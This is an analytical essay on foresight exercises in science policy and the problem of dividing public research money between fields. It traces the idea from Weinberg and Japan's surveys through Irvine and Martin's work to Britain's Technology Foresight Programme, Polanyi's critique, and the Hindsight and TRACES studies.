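# Foresight exercises in science policy and the problem of picking winners in research funding

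## Why governments try to choose between fields of research

A foresight exercise is an organised consultation about the long-term future of science, technology and society, meant to inform decisions a government has to take now. The Japanese government pioneered the practice in the early 1970s. John Irvine and Ben Martin, two researchers at the University of Sussex, named it in 1984, and it spread across Europe and beyond in the 1990s. *Living with foresight*, published in Physics World in 1998, describes the usual design. The organisers split the economy into 15 or so sectors, appoint a panel of experts from business, government and universities for each, and ask what science and technology the country will need over the next 10 to 20 years. Many of the early exercises were meant to help ministers decide which fields of research should get more public money and which should get less.

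### Two levels of choice

Governments divide research money at two levels. At the lower level, a funding body chooses between projects in the same field. If ten chemists apply for grants and there is money for three, other chemists read the proposals and rank them. This process, peer review, is the most widely used way of choosing between competing proposals, according to *Peer review for science funding* (Tartari and Kolympiris, 2022). At the higher level, someone has to decide how much money chemistry gets in total, compared with oceanography or linguistics.

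The current British budget involves choices both between fields and between projects. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public funder of research, has £38.6 billion for the four years from April 2026. *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* assigns £3.3 billion of that to projects that applicants propose themselves. UKRI divides most of this money between subjects before researchers compete for it: £1,170 million for the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, £453 million for the Medical Research Council, and £167 million for the Arts and Humanities Research Council. Engineering and the physical sciences therefore start with about seven times as much as the arts and humanities, regardless of the quality of the proposals in each.

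Peer review is little help in the initial division of money between fields. Chemists who can tell a good chemistry proposal from a bad one have no special competence in oceanography, and few people know both fields well. The US National Academies, in *The Stakes in Research Assessment* (2007), pointed out that different fields bring different kinds of benefit to different people, so citizens who agree on all the facts may still disagree about which field is worth more. Citation counts are also a poor basis for comparing fields because publishing and citing habits vary between disciplines.

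Reviewers also have an interest in the outcome. Adda and Ottaviani (2023) write in *Grantmaking, Grading on a Curve, and the Paradox of Relative Evaluation* that experts can evaluate projects in their own area but tend to press for more money for that area at the expense of others. If a funder compares raw scores across panels, each panel can bring money to its field by scoring generously. The US National Institutes of Health ran into a version of this problem and from 1988 converted scores into percentiles within each panel. This stops the inflation but also discards any information the scores might have held about how fields compare.

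A funder can try to avoid the judgement altogether. In slides from 2019, Ottaviani, in *Resource Allocation across Fields*, called the split between fields the "thorniest question in research funding" and described the two commonest answers. The US National Science Foundation fixes a budget for each field in advance. The European Research Council (ERC) uses a formula in which each field's share of the money equals its share of the applications:

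budget of field *i* = (applications in field *i* ÷ applications in all fields) × total budget

If a funder divides its budget between fields in proportion to the number of applications, applicants in each field have the same chance of success. With €100 million to spend, a field with 300 applications gets €75 million and one with 100 gets €25 million. Fields where reviewers agree closely about quality attract fewer applications, and so less money, because weaker candidates can see that they will lose and do not apply. When reviewers disagree, more people apply because they think they have a chance.

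Adda and Ottaviani tested this on a 2014 reform, when the ERC began applying its formula across all subjects together instead of separately within the life sciences, the physical sciences, and the social sciences and humanities. They measured disagreement from reviewers' grades at the Research Council of Norway. A field with one standard deviation more disagreement gained about 0.4 of a standard deviation in applications and budget share. After the reform, funding for the social sciences and humanities rose by 60 percent and funding for the life sciences fell by 20 percent. The shift may have been good, but the formula would have produced it whether or not the humanities had become more promising, and no one had argued that they had.

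The other course is to judge the fields openly, against stated criteria. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, made the best-known early attempt. His *Criteria for scientific choice* (Weinberg, 1964) accepted that the fields were "incommensurable" but held that society would have to choose between them anyway, because the demands of science would eventually outgrow what society could give. He separated internal criteria, which concern whether a field is ripe for progress and its people are competent, from external ones, which concern its value to technology, to society and to the rest of science. He then graded the fields, and the Effective Altruism Forum post *Criteria for scientific choice I, II* reproduces his assessments at length. He gave molecular biology an A+ for scientific merit. He thought high-energy physics had excellent people and plenty to do, but he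 rated its bearing on human welfare and technology as "essentially nil", and it needed a great deal of money and, above all, talent.

Victor Weisskopf, who then ran CERN, the European laboratory for high-energy physics, replied within months. In Weisskopf and Weinberg's *Two open letters* (1964), he accepted all three of Weinberg's external criteria but rejected the verdict on his field. CERN's budget depended on how that disagreement was resolved.

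### Responsive, directed and strategic

Responsive funding supports projects that researchers propose themselves, on any subject, while directed funding is reserved for subjects the funder has named in advance. UKRI's £3.3 billion for applicant-led projects is responsive. Its £8.3 billion for "strategic government and societal priorities" is largely directed, and includes £1,133 million for artificial intelligence and £426 million for quantum technologies. Another £8.9 billion goes to English universities as block grants, which fit neither category because universities may spend them on research as they see fit. Richard Jones, a physicist and specialist in innovation policy at the University of Manchester, told Times Higher Education, in *Will UKRI's funding buckets shore up UK research's sandcastle?*, that the new arrangement was the biggest upheaval in British research funding since the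 1980s and a much more "state-led" approach.

Directed funding still needs peer review, but only among proposals in the field the funder has already chosen. A call for proposals in quantum technology, for example, will attract more good proposals than the funder can pay for, and someone who knows the subject has to choose between them.

Most of the argument about foresight concerns strategic research, which is basic research that a funder supports because it expects the results to underpin practical uses later. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian Standard Research Classification (ASRC), 1998* places it between pure basic research, which seeks knowledge with no further benefit in view, and applied research, which aims at a specific application. Strategic basic research goes into "specified broad areas in the expectation of useful discoveries". The same experiment could be classed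 as pure or strategic basic research, depending on the funder's reason for paying for it.

Strategic research is hard to judge because nobody can yet name the product it will lead to. Weinberg thought that an applied project should compete with other ways of reaching the same goal. For birth control in India, for example, he thought research on new contraceptives should compete for money with the distribution of existing ones. A funder of strategic research can't make that comparison. It has only an expectation about a broad area, and it needs some basis for that expectation.

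### Why the choice became acute

While budgets grew quickly, few people had to choose between fields, because a new field could be funded without taking money from an old one. Harvey Brooks, in *The Problem of Research Priorities* (1978), recalled that American science had grown by 7 to 9 percent a year in real terms even during the 1930s. US federal funding for science then peaked in about 1966. By the time Brooks wrote, support per active academic investigator had fallen by more than half in real terms. He noted that the end of growth surprised scientists even though many people had predicted it.

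Research costs were also rising. In *Science Policy*, an essay written in 1985 for the board advising British ministers on the science budget but first published four decades later, Metcalfe and Georghiou (2026) described a "sophistication factor", which makes research costs rise faster than general prices as experiments need more elaborate equipment and larger teams. A budget that keeps pace with inflation therefore buys less science each year. Metcalfe and Georghiou expected setting priorities to matter more over the following decade. They thought peer review would cope badly, because it had always struggled to compare even neighbouring specialisms and would now have to redefine what counted as first-rate. The pressure continued into the 1990s, when the Office of Technology Assessment's *Federally Funded Research* (1991) warned the US Congress in much the same terms of rising demands for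 research funds and tight budgets.

Governments also began to ask what they were getting for the money. Metcalfe and Georghiou took the question literally and proposed to treat strategic research as an investment. The method is to add up the expected benefits of a programme, subtract its expected costs, and shrink each sum according to how far off it lies:

net present value = Σ *B*(*t*) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t* − Σ *R*(*t*) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

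Here *B*(*t*) is the net benefit in year *t*, *R*(*t*) is the cost of the research in that year, and *r* is the interest rate. A funder with a limited budget would rank programmes by this value and fund them in order until the money ran out.

In their worked example, a programme costs £1 million in present value and lasts five years, and another five years pass before anybody uses the results. At 10 percent interest, and counting benefits only up to year twenty, it has to bring in about £362,000 a year to break even, compared with £100,000 at no interest. At rates of 10 percent or more, benefits that arrive after twenty years count for almost nothing, which is a problem for defenders of basic research, who usually appeal to the distant future.

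The arithmetic is easy, as Metcalfe and Georghiou conceded, but the inputs are hard to estimate. Someone has to predict which products a line of research will lead to, when firms will adopt them, and what rival technologies will exist by then. Metcalfe and Georghiou thought that even rough bounds would filter out bad programmes, and suggested spending 1 percent of the science budget on such investigations. They also doubted that officials should second-guess industry about which areas would be profitable, and hoped that priorities would emerge from closer work between researchers and firms. An official who accepted their framework in 1985 therefore needed informed opinion about the next twenty years, which peer review did not provide.

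Japan had caught up with its European rivals in many industries and overtaken them in some, while European governments worried that they had reacted too late to information technology. Japan had also been surveying its experts about future technology for more than a decade, so it was natural to suspect that the surveys had helped. The coincidence is weak evidence that they did, because Japan did many other things differently from Europe in those years, and a rich, fast-growing country can afford surveys that contribute nothing to its growth.

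### Foresight, forecasts and winners

A forecast is a checkable statement of what will happen, and often when, such as "Doctors will routinely use a vaccine against malaria by 2015". A foresight exercise is a process of consultation that usually collects forecasts, sometimes in large numbers, but its organisers have other aims as well. In *Impact of technology foresight*, an evidence review for the British innovation foundation Nesta, Harper (2013) lists building common visions and linking people who do not normally work together among the uses of foresight. An exercise might achieve these even if most of its forecasts turned out to be wrong.

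The distinction between foresight and prediction is fair, but it can make foresight hard to criticise. A sponsor can point to the forecasts that come true and, when others fail, say that prediction was never the aim. This defence only partly works when a government set up the exercise to steer money towards promising fields, because calling a field promising involves a view about what will come of it.

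People use "picking winners" to mean choosing firms in industrial policy and choosing fields or technologies in research policy. *The impact of foresight on innovation policy-making* (Havas, Schartinger and Weber, 2010) applies the phrase to the industrial policy of the 1960s, when governments selected promising sectors and large companies and gave them financial and other support. By the late 1970s officials had lost confidence that they knew enough to do this well, and many turned to improving the general conditions for innovation. Harper complains that critics of foresight confuse the two meanings, even though selecting a technology need not favour any particular firm.

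Part of the usual case against governments choosing firms does not apply to choosing fields of research. A minister who declines to back a company can leave the decision to investors, who risk their own money. Metcalfe and Georghiou called the idea of a market for fundamental science "simply fanciful", chiefly because nobody can own basic knowledge securely enough to sell it. A government that pays for such research has to divide the money between fields, even if it only repeats last year's shares. The other part of the case, that officials know too little about the future, applies just as much to fields. Choosing fields and choosing firms can also overlap in practice. UKRI uses the same list of favoured sectors for much of its £8.3 billion of targeted research and for much of a further £7.4 billion that supports innovative companies.

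A foresight exercise raises two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether experts can foresee which developments will come, and roughly when. The second is whether a government that acts on their views spends its money better than it otherwise would have. Experts might be right about a field so obviously promising that every funder was already funding it heavily, in which case the exercise changed nothing. They might be right about the science while firms abroad collected the profits, a worry that Metcalfe and Georghiou already had about British research. Or they might get most of their dates wrong and still move money out of a field that had kept its share from habit. The first question can be answered by checking old forecasts against what happened, once enough time has passed. The second requires a comparison with what the government would have funded,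 and what researchers would have achieved, without the exercise.

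## Irvine and Martin's case for foresight

By the early 1980s the British government had been trying for some years to set national priorities for research, with little success. The task was assigned to the Advisory Council for Applied Research and Development (ACARD), a group of senior research managers from industry and government. In *Panel To Rank U.K. Priorities*, Fishlock reported a former chairman's explanation for the failure. Whenever the council considered cutting a programme, one member would defend it passionately and the rest would change their minds.

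In July 1983 ACARD and the Cabinet Office commissioned the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex to study techniques for identifying promising areas of science. The unit worked on both innovation and the long-term future, an unusual combination at the time. Martin's *Curriculum Vitae* (2005) gives the fee as £13,000 and the end date as January 1984. Irvine and Martin published their book, *Foresight in Science: Picking the Winners*, later in 1984.

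Irvine and Martin had spent the previous few years measuring how well large research facilities performed. Martin had trained as a physicist, and one of their projects assessed CERN, the laboratory Weisskopf was running when he answered Weinberg. That work mostly concerned past achievements, whereas ACARD wanted to know about fields that had yet to achieve much. Irvine and Martin reviewed how governments around the world planned research for the long term, and with what success. In the book, they studied other people's foresight and did not attempt an exercise of their own. Their evidence for the benefits was largely what industrialists, academics and officials thought they had gained.

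Martin (2010), in *The origins of the concept of "foresight" in science and technology*, explained that he and Irvine took the word from "hindsight", the name of an American project that had traced new weapons back to the research behind them. Andersen, Johnston and Saritas (2017), summarising his account in *FTA and Innovation Systems*, describe it as a convenient label for various techniques and procedures meant to find areas of basic research with strategic potential. H. G. Wells had called for professors of foresight in the 1930s, and French planners had used the word *prospective* for something similar since 1957. Their book's subtitle closely matched the Cabinet Office's request and used a phrase that had already lost favour in industrial policy.

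### What impressed them about Japan

There was little foresight to review. Martin described the state of the field before 1990 in the opening chapter of the United Nations Industrial Development Organization's *International Practice in Technology Foresight* (2002). Technology forecasting began in the American defence sector in the late 1950s, and the US Navy and Air Force ran large exercises in the 1960s. Forecasting lost much of its standing when forecasters failed to foresee the 1973 oil crisis. France had several foresight initiatives in the early 1980s, and Sweden, Canada and Australia began to experiment later in the decade. The governments of the United States, Britain and West Germany did comparatively little.

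In the United States, "comparatively little" meant advisory boards at the agencies and reviews of whole research fields that the national academies carried out for the government. In *Research Funding as an Investment* (1986), the Office of Technology Assessment described these reviews as the informed judgement of scientists on the state of their own subjects, but would not call any of them true forecasting or strategic planning. For an example of such planning and forecasting it turned to Japan, and it took its account largely from Irvine and Martin's book. Only Japan had run a comprehensive programme for more than a decade, so a comparison of several countries rested heavily on the Japanese case.

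Japan's Science and Technology Agency sent a team to consult American experts in the late 1960s. It made its first 30-year forecast in 1970 and repeated the exercise roughly every five years. Irvine and Martin described a survey of more than 2,000 people from government, universities and industry, who answered questions about future developments and then commented on one another's answers. The forecasters started from economic and social needs, looked for research that might meet them, and only then set priorities. Each forecast had an exploratory version, which recorded what people expected to happen given what they knew, and a normative version, which set an objective and a date for reaching it.

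The agency's surveys covered all of science and technology, which made them too general for most companies to plan with. A second layer of forecasting, organised around the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), dealt with one industrial sector at a time:

- Firms kept track of research around the world and made their own confidential forecasts about specific products.
- Employees of those firms met in an informal working group of their trade association to discuss long-range goals.
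- Consultants used the group's comments to design a survey of the whole sector.
- MITI publicised the results within the sector, looked for agreement between sectors, and worked the outcome into a long-term research plan, which it revised every three to five years.

Irvine and Martin thought that influence in Japan ran mostly from industry to government. They considered it a myth that the country was "Japan, Inc.", as foreign observers at the time often called it, where ministry officials decided what industry would do. In their account, MITI spent most of its effort finding out what firms already believed and where they agreed. It imposed a priority only as a last resort, for example when two sectors had each settled on a programme and one had to go first.

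Irvine and Martin preferred forecasts built from below for practical reasons. They argued that officials who forecast from the top draw on a narrow range of information. These officials also annoy the people who have to carry out the plan, because scientists feel that nobody consulted them and companies think they are better judges of what will sell. A forecast built from below could combine what researchers thought possible with what firms thought customers would want, and Irvine and Martin held that successful innovation needs both.

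Japanese participants reported several benefits. The surveys made busy people think about the distant future at regular intervals. The overview of all fields helped them notice early that a development in one might matter in another. Firms could see what the rest of their industry was planning. The surveys also helped the government set priorities. No forecast led directly to a policy decision, but forecasts narrowed the range of views that people could reasonably hold on a question, which brought them closer to agreement.

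The surveys therefore partly collected respondents' intentions. A research director who expects a new kind of semiconductor within eight years may expect it because the company has just started work on it. Such information is useful and hard for an outside forecaster to get. But collecting it is different from predicting what will happen regardless of anyone's plans, and it works best where a few hundred firms carry out most of the research in question.

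Irvine and Martin's main conclusion was that the process of producing forecasts mattered much more than the forecasts. They summed up the benefits in five words or phrases beginning with C:

| The five Cs | What the process does |
| --- | --- |
| Communication | Puts people from different groups and professions in touch, in person or through the survey |
| Concentration on the future | Makes them think periodically about the long term |
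| Coordination | Lets them adjust their research plans to one another's |
| Consensus | Produces agreement on priorities for strategic research |
| Commitment | Leaves them feeling bound to the outcome |

This list is in Irvine and Martin's first book, from 1984, though later writers sometimes credit it to their second, from 1989. The Office of Technology Assessment reported the list in 1986, and *Foresight in science and technology* (Martin, 1995) cites page 144 of the 1984 book for it.

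None of the five requires the forecasts to be right. Commitment makes it harder to tell whether they were, because people who feel bound to a prediction work to fulfil it. The Office of Technology Assessment counted such self-fulfilling prophecies among the attractions of the Japanese system. They probably are an attraction for a company that wants its suppliers to move in the same direction. A government choosing between fields has more reason to worry, since an industry can agree on a mediocre technology, commit to it, and make the forecast come true at the expense of something better.

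Irvine and Martin also saw drawbacks in forecasts of this kind. The forecasts encouraged conservatism, and they led to excessive competition, presumably because every firm had read the same list. Irvine and Martin thought the benefits had so far outweighed these drawbacks, but they warned that the balance might change as Japan moved into basic research, where unconventional ideas matter more. This warning was awkward for their British readers, because ACARD had asked specifically about basic research with strategic potential.

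### Did foresight make Japan successful?

Japan attracted attention in the 1980s because its economy was doing so well. Irvine and Martin had other reasons for admiring the Japanese system, above all its thoroughness, but they might have paid less attention if a struggling country had run the same forecasting surveys. Because Japan was chosen partly for its prosperity, its example is weak evidence that forecasting helps countries prosper.

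The dates don't fit very well either. Japan's fastest growth came in the 1950s and 1960s and was over by about 1973, but the first survey took place only in 1970. In Metcalfe and Georghiou's worked example, a research programme lasts five years and another five pass before anyone uses the results. On that timetable, research that the government funded because of the first survey would have reached the market around 1980. That research could have contributed to the electronics and computing industries that worried Europe when Irvine and Martin were writing, but it can't explain how Japan had caught up in the preceding decades.

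Cause and effect may also run in the opposite direction. Companies that invest heavily in research, follow developments abroad and already talk to each other through trade associations will give informed answers to a survey and know how to use the results. Irvine and Martin thought the surveys were partly responsible for the strong agreement among Japanese firms about which developments would matter. They may have been right, but firms that already agreed would have produced the same survey results, and there was no way to observe Japan without the surveys for comparison.

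The best direct evidence is about whether companies used the forecasts. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy asked companies for their opinion of the fourth survey, and Martin reported the replies in the UNIDO volume. Of nearly 250 respondents, 59 percent called the results very important and another 36 percent called them worthwhile. These figures are high, even allowing for the institute's own involvement in forecasting and the fact that companies with no interest in the survey had little reason to reply. They suggest that firms read the forecasts and found them helpful. They don't show whether the firms chose better projects as a result, and they are even weaker evidence of how well the Japanese government divided its own research budget.

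The Japanese economy stagnated in the 1990s while the surveys continued on schedule. It would be silly to blame the surveys for that, and crediting them with the earlier boom calls for the same caution.

The United States led the world in basic science with hardly any civilian foresight, which makes it even harder to argue from the comparison that foresight explained success. Rodney Nichols of Rockefeller University defended the American system to a congressional task force in October 1985, in testimony that the Office of Technology Assessment set beside its account of Japan. Many agencies paid for research, each for its own purposes. Nichols admitted that they sometimes paid for overlapping work, but he argued that the system protected research from changes of fashion and from the occasional ignorance of its managers. He reasoned that some money should go to all good ideas because nobody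 can tell in advance which results will matter.

Nichols was proposing an expensive hedge. A country with a small research budget can't support everything that looks good, so his argument was less useful to Britain or the Netherlands than to the United States. It does show that Japan offered one model among several. The Japanese evidence is more convincing on the narrower point that surveys and sector groups got people talking and planning together. The participants were in a position to know that, but they couldn't have observed whether it made the country richer.

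### "The only plausible response"

The second book had a larger budget. The Dutch Ministry of Education and Science paid £76,000 for the study behind it, which ran from September 1987 to July 1989. The study's title described it as a review of attempts to match research to "tomorrow's needs". The book came out in two editions in 1989, and neither had the word "winners" in its title, as the first book had. The London edition was *Research Foresight: Priority-Setting in Science*, and the ministry's edition was *Research Foresight: Creating the Future*.

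Martin and Irvine called foresight "the only plausible response" to conflicts over priorities. They said these conflicts arose because experiments cost more every year, money was limited, decisions about science had become very complicated, and governments wanted value for money and some social or economic relevance. They argued that foresight offered, "at least in principle", a systematic way to cope with this complexity, especially when a decision involved several fields.

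Martin gave a fuller version of the argument in the UNIDO volume. New technologies, and the strategic research behind them, are often too risky, too expensive or too far from the market for companies to fund alone, so governments have to pay part of the cost and choose which work to support. In the past those choices "just 'emerged' from the policy process" without anyone having to defend them. Martin presented foresight as a more systematic way to make them, though not a panacea.

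Most of this is hard to dispute. A procedure that makes people state their reasons is worth trying if the alternative is last year's budget plus whatever the best-connected professors can get. But "only" is too strong, because funders have other options. They can divide money by formula, as the European Research Council later did, grade fields against published criteria, as Weinberg wanted, or leave the choice to several independent agencies and accept some duplication. Each of these has faults, and foresight might still be preferable to all of them, but showing that requires a comparison, and a study of foresight exercises could supply only one side of it.

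It is also unclear why consultation should end a conflict over money. ACARD's members knew one another and had met for years, but they still could not agree to cut anything. In Japan the participants were mostly discussing where to expand. People agree more easily on a list of promising fields when nobody's budget will be cut, and Martin and Irvine were recommending foresight to countries where some budgets would be.

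Resolving a conflict is also different from resolving it correctly. *Picking the Winners* implied that foresight would find the right fields, whereas the 1989 claim could hold if foresight merely produced a decision that scientists, companies and ministries were willing to accept. Martin moved further in this direction in 1995, suggesting after a look at Dutch exercises that coproduction and co-ownership of the results be added to the original five Cs. Both concern who takes part and who feels responsible afterwards.

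### From the Cabinet Office to the White Paper

In Britain, the Advisory Council for Applied Research and Development (ACARD), which had sponsored the first study, took up the matter itself, and by October 1985 an ACARD study group had reported on exploitable areas of science. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Government Machinery* (2014) lists a 272-page file of government papers on the subject for that month among the prime minister's records. The public version of the report, ACARD's *Exploitable areas of science* (1986), was a 72-page booklet. It had Thatcher's attention, since the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Science & Technology* (2014) records that her office dealt with its publication and with printing a letter from her at the front.

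In 1983 ACARD had asked about "promising" areas of science. The change to "exploitable" made it relevant who would use the research, because whether British companies can exploit a discovery depends on their skills and markets as well as on the science. ACARD also proposed a standing forum of leaders from industry, government and science to decide how best to spend the country's research money. According to Fishlock, ministers hoped to find a well-known industrialist to chair it, and wanted it to persuade private companies to spend more on research themselves. This aim was rather different from choosing between fields of public research, and probably more comfortable for a council that had found choosing so difficult.

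A national foresight programme took several more years. In March 1992 the Office of Science and Technology, then part of the Cabinet Office, commissioned Martin to write about foresight again, this time for £11,000. His study became the Cabinet Office's *Research foresight and the exploitation of the science base* (1993). In May 1993 the government's White Paper on science, *Realising Our Potential*, announced a Technology Foresight Programme.

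The government justified the programme mainly by the small size of British science. POST, the office that advises Parliament on science and technology, traced the rationale to British science being only about 5 percent of the world's. William Stewart, the government's chief scientific adviser when the programme began, used the same figure in *One, two, three* (Stewart, 1996) and added that Britain had 1 percent of the world's population and faced growing competition from abroad. He recalled that the better companies had practised foresight for years, but that the idea was "alien and novel" in the public sector and the scientific community was ill prepared for it.

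The 5 percent figure supports being selective. A country that does 5 percent of the world's research will get most of its new knowledge from abroad whatever it does, and may do better with a few strong fields than with many weak ones. To justify a large consultation as the best way to choose those fields, the government also needed the argument that Irvine and Martin had been making since 1984.

It is harder to say how much their argument influenced ministers. The Cabinet Office was a sponsor of the 1983 study and of its successor in 1992, and the White Paper announced a programme in 1993. But the Netherlands, Germany, Australia and other countries had all started major exercises around 1990, so British ministers could also have been copying other countries. Martin advised on the idea, joined the programme's steering group and, in his articles of the mid-1990s, was its leading academic interpreter.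 He therefore had unusually good information about the programme but was not a disinterested judge of it.

The organisers of the British programme adapted the Japanese model. Links between universities and industry were weaker in Britain, so they added panels and meetings to the survey to build those links. France and Germany had begun by reusing a Japanese survey almost unchanged. This went badly in France, where some participants regarded the survey as a foreign tool and suspected that it might reveal French research to Japan. Martin advised in the UNIDO volume that a country could not just buy Japan's results and act on them, because its industries and laboratories had different strengths and it would miss the benefits of holding the discussion itself.

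### A model of the process, and a definition

In articles published in 1995 and 1996, Martin tried to describe foresight exercises in general terms. The general part of the 1995 article builds on the analysis in the 1989 book and adds newer cases from countries such as Germany, Australia and New Zealand. *Technology foresight* (1996) draws on six countries and proposes a model of the process, along with some of the factors that make it succeed or fail. The central part of a foresight exercise is bringing scientists, industrialists, officials and others together to identify strategic research and emerging technologies. A survey can help them do this but is not essential, and the Netherlands ran its exercise without one.

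Martin set out the requirements for foresight most fully in the UNIDO volume. Participants must look ahead systematically, generally between 5 and 30 years, which rules out both a visionary essay and an ordinary corporate plan. They must weigh scientific opportunities against what the economy and society are likely to want. They should concentrate on technologies that are still too early for companies to compete over, because that is where a government has a legitimate reason to pay. They should also consider social and environmental effects, including harmful ones, as well as profits. Later practitioners added stages before the discussion, to decide what the exercise is for and who will use it, and after it, to act on the conclusions and check whether the exercise was useful. They also warned that the stages seldom happen in order, since ministers may want advice before the panels have finished.

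These requirements come from a definition that writers on foresight often quote. Martin's version in the UNIDO volume describes foresight as a systematic attempt to look well ahead at society, the economy and the environment, as well as science and technology. Its aim is to identify the emerging generic technologies "likely to yield the greatest economic and social benefits" and the strategic research that underpins them. A generic technology is one that benefits several sectors at once.

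The full definition most likely first appeared in the 1993 Cabinet Office report or the 1995 article, although some authors credit it to the 1984 book and others to an article that Martin wrote with Ron Johnston in 1999. The 1984 book is too early because, by Martin's own later account, "foresight" was then shorthand for a set of techniques for finding useful areas of basic research. The 1999 article is too late because the abstract of Martin's 1996 article already has the closing phrase about economic and social benefits, almost word for word. The idea of a generic technology, which is part of the definition, goes back to at least 1993. When Martin defined the term in 2002, he cited page 51 of one of his 1993 publications, and only the Cabinet Office report is long enough to have a page 51.

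In 1984, Irvine and Martin were working for a council that wanted to find promising science, and they subtitled their book *Picking the Winners*. They already valued the process of foresight, as the five Cs show, but attributing the later definition to 1984 makes it look as though they had always regarded foresight as a broad conversation about the future of society.

In his later work, Martin put more weight on the idea that many futures are possible and that today's decisions help determine which one occurs. Under his definition, participants must still identify the technologies likely to bring the *greatest* benefits, which requires comparing fields that have not yet produced those benefits.

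## Whether promising fields can be identified in advance

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued two decades before *Picking the Winners* that no central body could judge well which fields of research would be most useful.

Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, compared research to a large jigsaw puzzle that a group of helpers must finish as fast as possible. If each helper takes a share of the pieces and works alone, hardly any pieces will fit together. The helpers do much better when they work in sight of one another, because each can see what has become possible whenever someone places a piece. If a single director tells everyone where to look, the group is no more effective than the director would be alone. Scientists follow each other's progress through publications, and Polanyi thought that published results coordinate their work roughly as prices coordinate a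 market.

The argument depends on Polanyi's claim that no scientist has a sound understanding of more than a tiny fraction of science, though each can also judge some neighbouring subjects. These areas of competence overlap, so scientists' judgements connect fields as distant as astronomy and medicine without anyone having to understand both. A committee of twenty distinguished people covers only a few of these areas.

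Polanyi was even more doubtful about predicting usefulness. He argued that science advances by unforeseeable steps and that its practical benefits, as by-products of those steps, are "doubly unpredictable". He gave the example of a BBC panel in January 1945, where someone asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical uses the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, though the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

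The story is less damaging to forecasting than Polanyi supposed. Two physicists in Birmingham had worked out in 1940 that a bomb was feasible, and by 1945 thousands of people were building one in secret. Polanyi and Russell were outsiders who had not heard about the work. Polanyi's other observation, about Einstein, is harder to answer. When Einstein began work on relativity around the turn of the century, a dozen or more major discoveries still had to be made before anyone could use it in a weapon, and no survey of physicists at the time could have listed them. Specialists may be able to forecast their own subject five years ahead but not forty. In *Science Forecasting*, May (2001) argued that methods based on current trends cannot predict breakthroughs in basic science, so defence plans that look more than 15 to 20 years ahead have to leave room for them.

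### The Royal Society's list of neglected subjects

Polanyi had also taken part in something close to a foresight exercise. In the summer of 1945 the University Grants Committee, which distributed public money to British universities, asked the Royal Society for lists of subjects that deserved more support. The Grants Committee worried that universities made appointments according to fashion and left important subjects uncovered. The Royal Society's committees, one for each main division of science, wrote the lists. Polanyi sat on the chemistry committee, although he had already told the society that he thought the project was pointless at best.

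He found the chemists' list vague and trivial. Sir Charles Darwin, the physicist who had signed the original request, called the committees' reports "rather disappointing". After a year the society sent the universities a circular that singled out seven proposals for new schools of research, and the universities seem to have ignored it. The chemists had wanted a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester mentioned this to Polanyi, the professor of physical chemistry there.

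A single failure can't establish Polanyi's conclusion that the Royal Society had demonstrated an impossibility in the way physicists do. The society's lists of deserving subjects had no money attached, so universities had little reason to read them. The society collected the lists from specialists looking at their own subjects, and it had no obvious way to compare them. The episode does show that eminent scientists may have little of interest to say when asked which subjects deserve more support.

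Polanyi wanted funders to spend less where the yield of good science was low and more at the "growing points of science". His main test was whether outstanding people were coming forward in a subject. The University of Manchester had appointed four successive physics professors from what were then rare specialities, including Ernest Rutherford for radioactivity. Polanyi thought the university had been right each time to choose professors for their ability and ignore gaps in coverage.

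Polanyi accepted that someone has to choose between fields, but he rejected choosing them for their expected usefulness or from a central plan. His rule usefully relies on talent that has already appeared, but it works better for professorships than for a particle accelerator, which a government has to build in full or not at all. The rule also requires standards of merit to be the same across science. Polanyi believed they were, but review panels at the National Institutes of Health did not all score to the same standard. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, suggests taking Polanyi's warnings seriously while moderating his main conclusions, which seems about right.

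Supporters of foresight reply more directly that they accept knowledge is dispersed and offer foresight as a way to collect it. Miles (2016), in *Foresight for STI*, gives this as one reason for wide participation, since no single body has all the knowledge needed to see future opportunities and know how to seize them. A survey of 2,000 people does reach many more of those who hold this knowledge than a committee. But it reaches them only once every few years, with questions written by someone else, whereas the helpers in Polanyi's jigsaw respond to each new piece as it is placed. A survey will capture what researchers already expect and mostly miss what they notice afterwards.

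### Tracing inventions back to their origins

In the 1960s, American funding agencies tried to settle part of this argument by tracing technologies that worked back to the research behind them, to see whether the researchers had practical aims.

The Department of Defense did the first such study, whose name later suggested "foresight" to Irvine and Martin. Colonel Raymond Isenson, who directed it, reported the results in the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969). Teams of specialists compared each of twenty recent weapons and other pieces of military equipment, such as the Polaris missile and the C-141 transport aircraft, with its predecessor. They looked for the new science or technology that made it better and traced this back to "events", each a new idea together with the work that tested it. They found 710 events, although each team had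 only about three months per system and ignored anything from before the end of the Second World War.

More than 85 percent of the technological events came after a group working on an application had defined the problem. Only a handful of the events were basic science. Where basic research contributed, it took about nine years to reach a weapon if the researchers had worked on an assigned problem, and sometimes 20 years or more if they had not.

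These results alarmed people who believed in undirected research, and the National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of it, commissioned another study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covered five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites and matrix isolation, a technique for trapping unstable molecules in a solid so that chemists can study them. TRACES followed events as far back as the 1850s and sorted them into research with no practical mission, research with one, and development. Research with no mission made up about 70 percent of the events and was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The events behind ferrites, ceramic magnets used in early computer memories, ran from crystal chemistry in 1895 to commercial use in the early 1950s.

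The results of Hindsight and TRACES conflict less than they seem to. Hindsight started its count in 1945, so it could not find research that was mostly finished by 1935. Comparing a missile with its predecessor also excluded the science they shared, where most of the old basic research would be. The Hindsight method therefore suits studying how to improve an existing technology, while TRACES examined where new kinds of technology come from. Isenson himself said that nobody should use his figures to judge the total stock of scientific knowledge, and he doubted that people ignorant of wave mechanics could have invented the transistor.

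Each agency also found that the kind of research it funded was the kind that worked. The Department of Defense used its results to justify further requests for research money. *Project Hindsight Versus Traces* (Lane, 2023) accuses the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit an objective analysis, which is harsh on the Foundation and generous to the Department. The National Cancer Institute later traced thirteen advances in cancer research and concluded that all of its own funding mechanisms had contributed significantly.

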